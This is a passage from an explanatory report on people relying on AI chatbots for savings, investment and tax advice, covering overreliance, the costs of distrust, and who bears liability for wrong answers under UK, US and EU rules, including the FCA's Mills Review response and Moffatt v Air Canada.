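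Researchers can count how often people accept a false date or a wrong tax rate. But life choices have no clear benchmark for a correct answer, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, so uncritical agreement is harder to detect even though it may matter more. Most of the experiments on whether people check answers therefore use questions of fact or stated requirements, and they probably understate overreliance on personal advice.

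People seem to sense the difference between dilemmas that an established financial principle can settle and those that come down to preference. Kapadia and colleagues wrote dilemmas of both kinds. Participants were 0.29 standard deviations less worried about harm or misleading advice when such a principle existed, and 0.44 standard deviations more worried when the stakes were high. But worrying about advice doesn't give people a way to check it, and those with the most reason to ask for it are often the least able to judge it.

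A saver can still check parts of a recommendation by looking up every rate and limit it relies on and seeing whether it mentions the card debt or the house deposit. These checks will catch a false rule or a missing fact, but they won't show whether the chatbot gave those facts sensible weight.

### The cost of refusing good help

Distrust can also lead to mistakes. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were better at rejecting its wrong answers, but they also rejected many right ones, so their suspicion slightly lowered their accuracy overall. The chatbot was designed to be wrong half the time, which made suspicion more useful than it would usually be. If a chatbot were right nine times in ten, someone who doubted every answer equally would reject nine right answers for every wrong one.

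A partly wrong answer can also be worth following. ChatGPT gave Jenkin too high a rate for the Marcus savings account, but a saver who moved £25,000 there from an account paying 1% would still earn an extra £688 a year at the true rate of 3.75%. A saver who spotted the error, decided chatbots were useless for questions about savings and left the money where it was would miss out on that extra interest. Checking the rate and then moving the money would be better than either.

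Automated help can improve real decisions. Ahmed and colleagues cite an earlier randomized FCA trial in which a simple automated advice tool significantly improved borrowers' repayment choices. That tool had one narrow job, so its success is weak evidence about general-purpose chatbots, but borrowers who refused it would have been worse off.

The FCA survey found that few people who ask a chatbot about a financial product then ignore the answer. Most people who rely on chatbots too little probably never ask them. In the same survey, 24% of consumers said that nothing on a list of safeguards and benefits, including clear legal protection and a proven record of accuracy, would make them more likely to use AI for their finances. Never asking does no harm to someone who already has a good adviser or manages well alone, but someone who pays for no advice, keeps everything in a current account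 and would have acted on a plain explanation of the alternatives may lose a good deal.

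## Who is responsible when someone acts on a wrong answer?

A 60-year-old in England has £40,000 saved and needs all of it in two years to pay off her mortgage. She explains this, asks whether to move the money into a particular global share fund, and is told that it suits her. She invests, the market falls, and two years later she sells for £28,000. A savings account paying 4% would have given her £43,264, so the bad recommendation cost her about £15,300. Her chances of getting that back depend mostly on who gave the answer.

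| | General-purpose chatbot | Authorised firm's own chatbot | Human adviser who used a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes her a duty | The AI company, but only under general law and its own terms | The firm, under FCA rules | The adviser's firm, under FCA rules |
| Who hears a complaint | The company, then a court | The firm, then the Financial Ombudsman Service | The firm, then the Financial Ombudsman Service |
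| Who pays | Usually she does | The firm | The firm or its insurer |

If an authorised firm's chatbot made the recommendation, the firm had to make sure it was suitable for the customer, and a share fund is a poor choice for money that must pay off a mortgage in two years. She can complain to the firm, which normally has eight weeks to reply. If she is unhappy with the reply, she can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free and can order the firm to put her in roughly the financial position she would be in if the advice had been suitable. If the firm has gone bust, she can claim from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme (FSCS), which has covered up to £85,000 per person for bad investment advice since 2019.

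Stan (2026) reports in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that regulated firms keep full responsibility for AI they buy from other companies, and that senior managers are accountable for the models in their area. A firm may be able to recover some of any compensation from its supplier, but that is a separate dispute, and the customer doesn't have to wait for it to be settled.

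The same goes for a human adviser who pastes her details into a chatbot and forwards the reply. Fidelity's *AI in financial advice and FCA expectations*, a guide for advisers, explains that the FCA has no separate AI rulebook and expects firms to apply their existing duties to these tools. The main ones are the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to aim for good customer outcomes, and the rules that make a named senior manager accountable. She doesn't need to know that the adviser used AI, because her complaint is about the recommendation.

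With a general-purpose chatbot, she has none of this. She probably bought the fund through an authorised investment platform, and the ombudsman could hear a complaint about the platform. But a platform that only carries out a customer's order for an ordinary fund doesn't have to check that the fund suits her, so the complaint would probably fail.

### Suing the company behind the chatbot

She could still go to court. Her loss is above the £10,000 limit for most small claims in England and Wales, so she would risk paying some of the company's legal costs if she lost the case.

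A negligence claim would start from *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). An advertising agency lost money after relying on a bank's favourable reference for a client. The House of Lords decided that someone who gives careless information can owe a duty to a person who reasonably relies on it, even without a contract. The agency still lost its case because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility".

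OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 barred people from using its services to provide tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Under its terms of use, users were not to treat output as a substitute for professional advice. The American version capped liability at the greater of $100 and what the user had paid in the previous 12 months, which is $240 for someone who paid $20 a month for the full year. Anthropic's consumer terms in 2025 went further and barred users from relying on Claude's output to buy or sell securities, because Anthropic is not a broker or a registered investment adviser.

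These terms may not fully protect the companies in the UK. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, an unfair term does not bind a consumer, and a company that sells a service can't contract out of the duty to use reasonable care. It is also awkward for a company to ban a use in its small print while its product readily answers such questions. But she would have to prove that the company owed her a duty, that it was careless and not just unlucky, and that she would otherwise have kept the money in savings, and few people would attempt that for £15,300.

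### Are chatbots already giving regulated advice?

International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says* reports that the FCA considers general-purpose chatbots unregulated but thinks tools specifically set up to give financial advice are probably regulated. The lawyer Gareth Fatchett disputes the FCA's view of general-purpose chatbots. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, he describes asking several widely available models for specific financial advice and argues that the FCA's position deserves serious scrutiny, though he concedes that there are "genuine legal complications".

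The FCA's guidance on what counts as advice gives this argument some support. The saver asked for a recommendation about a named fund, and neither a disclaimer nor a lack of personal detail would by itself take the answer outside article 53.

The FCA also has good arguments. Article 54 of the Regulated Activities Order excludes written advice in a periodical, or in a service of regularly updated news or information, if the principal purpose of the whole is neither to give investment advice nor to lead people to buy or sell. Parliament wrote that exclusion with newspapers in mind. Most chatbot conversations have nothing to do with investments, so a general-purpose chatbot might pass the purpose test, while a tool sold as an investment adviser would fail it. It is much less clear whether a chatbot is a "service comprising regularly updated news or information", particularly when it answers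 one person about her own mortgage. A court would also have to decide whether a company that supplies software is itself "advising" when it neither wrote nor saw the answer.

The dispute matters because giving regulated advice without authorisation is a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison. It also affects who pays, because section 27 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 may let a customer unwind a deal with an authorised firm if it came about through someone else's unauthorised regulated activity. In *Adams v Options UK Personal Pensions* (2021), the Court of Appeal allowed a man to do this after an unauthorised introducer had steered him into a pension. If chatbots were giving regulated advice unlawfully, the saver might have a similar claim against her investment platform. Her case would be weaker, because the pension company in *Adams* had dealt directly with the introducer,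 and a court can uphold a deal if the authorised firm didn't know about the breach. If she won, the platform would have to pay for the chatbot's mistake even though it had recommended nothing, which would be a strange result.

Firms that compete with chatbots also want the FCA to act. TISA, a trade body for savings and investment companies, told the regulator that people could act on unsuitable recommendations with no route to redress, according to mallowstreet's *FCA urged to act on unregulated AI tools*. The gap is real, but TISA's members also have a commercial reason to complain, because they pay for authorisation, compliance and compensation.

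### The Mills Review

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, to study how AI could change retail financial services by 2030. The FCA published the resulting report, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, on 6 July 2026. The first of its seven recommendations is to "secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter".

The Mills Review asks the FCA to examine the scale, nature and impact of general-purpose models outside its regulatory perimeter within three to six months, a period that ends in early January 2027. This includes how people use the models for savings, investments and pensions, according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Mills said a chatbot's personal recommendations could blur the boundary, and that continuous, adaptive ones may start to look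 like regulated advice. For example, a chatbot that remembers the saver's mortgage and updates its suggestion every month is much more like an adviser than a newspaper.

The review also suggests giving the FCA direct powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, according to Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services*. The Competition and Markets Authority can already use that Act to decide that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, whereas the FCA has to go to court. Consumer law applies to AI companies whether or not they give regulated advice, so the FCA could act against a company that misleads people about what its chatbot can do, without first settling the argument over article 53. The new powers would make misleading practices easier to punish, but they would not give the saver access to the ombudsman.

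Another recommendation is a trusted AI service, run in the public interest, to improve people's financial capability. It could state current rules and explain options without steering anyone towards a product. It could also reduce wrong answers, especially for people who would otherwise use a free general-purpose chatbot. But somebody would still have to decide who compensates users when it makes a mistake, and a service that gave only guidance couldn't tell the saver whether to buy the fund.

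### The FCA's response

Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave the regulator's fullest response on 19 October in her speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026) at a Bloomberg event. *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the FCA was already working six of the seven recommendations into its existing projects, but does not name the seventh. Rusu also asked the companies behind general-purpose models to explain the limits of their financial information and advice through "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" (quoted in Grice, 2026, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*).

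This was only a request, and the FCA set no deadline. Consistent wording could correct the mistaken belief that the ombudsman or the FSCS covers chatbot advice, which standard accuracy warnings don't address. But a clearer disclaimer also helps the company that displays it, because under *Hedley Byrne*, someone who has just read a disclaimer of responsibility for a chatbot's financial advice will find it harder to show that relying on that advice was reasonable. A disclaimer alone informs savers that they carry the risk but doesn't move any of it to the company.

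Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said in October that the regulator would not advocate legislative change on AI despite the risks, and called its approach "the appropriate proportionate response", according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). In its account of how it regulates AI, the FCA argues that AI moves fast and that existing frameworks already deal with many of its risks without holding back growth. Nikhil Rathi, its chief executive, has also pointed out that legislation can be slow. The law on Buy Now Pay Later credit took about six years to come into force, Corporate Adviser reports. At that pace, a law drafted for the chatbots of 2026 could be badly out of date by the time it took effect in 2032.

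That case is convincing for banks and advisers, because the Consumer Duty and the suitability rules already apply to them whatever software they use. It is much weaker for general-purpose chatbots, because the FCA's position is that those rules don't apply to them. The FCA also stresses that the Government and Parliament decide what it regulates. If the FCA neither considers chatbots covered nor asks Parliament to cover them, the saver's position won't change.

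There is still a reasonable argument for leaving general-purpose chatbots outside the regulation of financial advice. If AI companies had the full duties of an adviser, they might block questions about investments, and many people who can't afford an adviser would lose help that is often better than none. A compromise would be to require the companies to correct known errors and report serious failures, but not to assess whether every answer suits the user. Parliament would probably have to legislate for that too.

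### Chatbots that can see or move money

The FCA takes a firmer line on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks as well as answering questions. On 24 November it published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), aimed at financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. A company whose agent starts transactions, moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions must work out which of those activities need authorisation, as Stan reports, and calling itself a technology provider does not remove the need. The FCA is already talking to companies that plan personal agents for UK consumers. It expects some to need authorisation at launch and others to need it later.

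Linking a chatbot to a bank account can bring its handling of account data and payments under UK financial regulation, but this doesn't automatically extend to its opinion about a fund. A company that gathers and displays a customer's account data generally needs to register with the FCA as an account information service, and one that starts payments needs authorisation to do so. A chatbot developer can meet the requirement by working with a firm that has the permission. The user can then complain to the ombudsman about that firm's part in the service, such as mishandled data.

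In November 2025 the American companies Intuit and OpenAI announced a deal to put Intuit's tax and personal finance apps in ChatGPT. Users can choose to let the apps use their financial data. When an answer that combines a chatbot's text with another company's software is wrong, the user first has to work out which one caused the error.

Access to accounts also makes it harder to argue that a recommendation was generic. If a chatbot could see the saver's mortgage payments and still recommended the share fund, it either based its answer on her circumstances or should have. According to Stan, the FCA notes that the personal context that models hold can make the legal questions harder.

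A UK bank must normally refund a payment that the customer did not authorise. But if a customer let an AI agent invest for her and it bought the wrong fund, the bank could argue that she had authorised the payment. Stan reports that the FCA is still asking whether a firm should accept a payment ordered by an agent at all.

### The airline that blamed its chatbot

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot involves Air Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that travellers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to a page with the correct rule, that the airline gave no refunds after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, and Air Canada refused the claim.

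In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the airline had to take reasonable care that its answers were accurate. The chatbot's link to the correct page did not excuse the airline, because a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is more reliable than another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, and C$812.02 in total with interest and fees.

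The reasoning in the Air Canada ruling also applies well to a bank whose chatbot misstates the bank's own terms. If the chatbot tells a customer that she can withdraw early from a fixed-rate account without a penalty, and she opens the account because of that, the bank is in much the same position as Air Canada. The ruling isn't binding on other courts, even in British Columbia. In the UK she would hardly need it, since the ombudsman could reach the same result more cheaply.

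The Air Canada case applies poorly to a general-purpose chatbot that misstates a tax rule or recommends a fund. Air Canada was answering a customer's question about its own fares on its own website, and could have honoured the answer. OpenAI can't honour a false ISA limit, because the government sets the limit. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms without giving the tribunal the relevant part, a mistake that an AI company with a prominent disclaimer is unlikely to repeat.

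### The US and the EU

American and European regulators treat firms that use AI much as the FCA does. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, reminded them in *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology, whether a firm builds the tool or buys it. The SEC's staff took the same approach to automated investment services in *Robo-Advisers* (2017). A registered adviser that advises clients through software still has a fiduciary duty to act in their best interest, and its online questionnaire must collect enough information to support suitable advice.

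The SEC has enforced these duties. In 2022 three Charles Schwab companies paid $187 million to settle charges over an automated service that held part of clients' money in cash. According to the SEC, Schwab's own data showed that the cash would leave clients worse off in most market conditions, but Schwab did not tell them. The companies settled without admitting or denying the findings. In 2023 the SEC proposed new rules on conflicts of interest in predictive software, but it withdrew them in June 2025, so the SEC still relies mainly on the older duties.

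For people who use AI tools on their own, the SEC and FINRA mainly offer warnings. In January 2024, they and state regulators warned in an investor alert, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Investment Fraud*, that AI-generated information can rest on inaccurate, incomplete or misleading data. Investors can usually take a complaint against a broker to FINRA arbitration, but FINRA has no authority over an AI company that isn't a member.

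Under Article 54 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/565, an investment firm that uses an automated system to make recommendations is still fully responsible for the suitability assessment. ESMA's 2024 statement on AI in retail investment services adds that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. The statement also covers staff who use public chatbots without their managers' approval, so the firm is still responsible if an adviser secretly consults ChatGPT. In 2025 ESMA warned investors that publicly available AI tools are unsupervised and have no duty to act in their best interests.

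The EU's new law on defective products, the revised Product Liability Directive, will not cover money lost by following a chatbot's bad investment advice. The directive expressly includes software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, but it covers only injury, damage to property and lost data.

Even when an authorised firm is at fault, customers outside the UK may be less well protected if it fails. The main American scheme for brokers' customers and the minimum cover required by EU law protect money and investments that a failed firm can't return, while the UK's Financial Services Compensation Scheme (FSCS) also compensates customers for bad advice.

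### Wrong tax returns

A taxpayer owes the correct amount of tax whoever made the mistake. Suppose a saver who earns £45,000 and has a £10,000 share gain fills in his tax return using the expired rates that Copilot and AI Overviews gave in the Which? test. He pays £490.80 too little, and he still owes HMRC that amount plus interest.

Relying on a chatbot can affect only the penalty. HMRC can't charge a penalty for an inaccurate return if the taxpayer took reasonable care. If he was careless, the penalty is up to 30% of the missing tax, or £147.24 in this case, and it can fall to nothing if he reports the error before HMRC starts asking about it. What counts as reasonable care depends on the person and the question. Someone who copied a published rate from a chatbot without checking the government's page will find that hard to defend. Someone who gave a chatbot full details of an obscure problem,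 opened the official guidance it cited and kept a record has a much better case.

In *Harber v HMRC*, Harber cited nine invented precedents to argue that she had a reasonable excuse for an earlier failure. She did not claim that a chatbot had caused that failure, so the case doesn't settle who is responsible when someone acts on a wrong answer.

In the US, the usual penalty for negligence is 20% of the underpaid tax. Someone who wrongly claims to be head of household and underpays by $1,544 could owe another $309. Taxpayers can avoid the penalty by showing reasonable cause and good faith, and relying on professional advice can be enough. But a chatbot's answer is unlikely to qualify, because the Tax Court's test in *Neonatology Associates v. Commissioner* (2000) requires the adviser to be a competent professional with enough expertise, and Treasury regulations define advice as the analysis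 or conclusion of "a person".

American courts have long rejected, and still usually reject, blaming tax software as an excuse for errors. In *Olsen v. Commissioner* (2011), however, the Tax Court cancelled the penalty for a man who had made one data-entry mistake in an unfamiliar program and had otherwise been careful. That reasoning could help someone who mistyped a figure into a chatbot, but not someone who relied on the chatbot to determine which rules applied.

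A client whose accountant used a chatbot still owes the tax, but may be able to recover the penalty and interest from the accountant. The tax is not normally a loss, because it was always due. Some tax software companies promise to reimburse penalties and interest caused by their program's calculation errors. Such a promise wouldn't help if a chatbot entered the wrong filing status and the program then calculated correctly.

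When a wrong answer leads someone to overpay tax, the authorities charge no penalty, but they may not notice the mistake either. The woman in the earlier example who filed as single paid $1,544 too much, and she generally has three years to correct the return and claim a refund. In the UK, taxpayers usually have four years to reclaim overpaid tax. Someone who never checks the chatbot's answer will probably miss the deadline.
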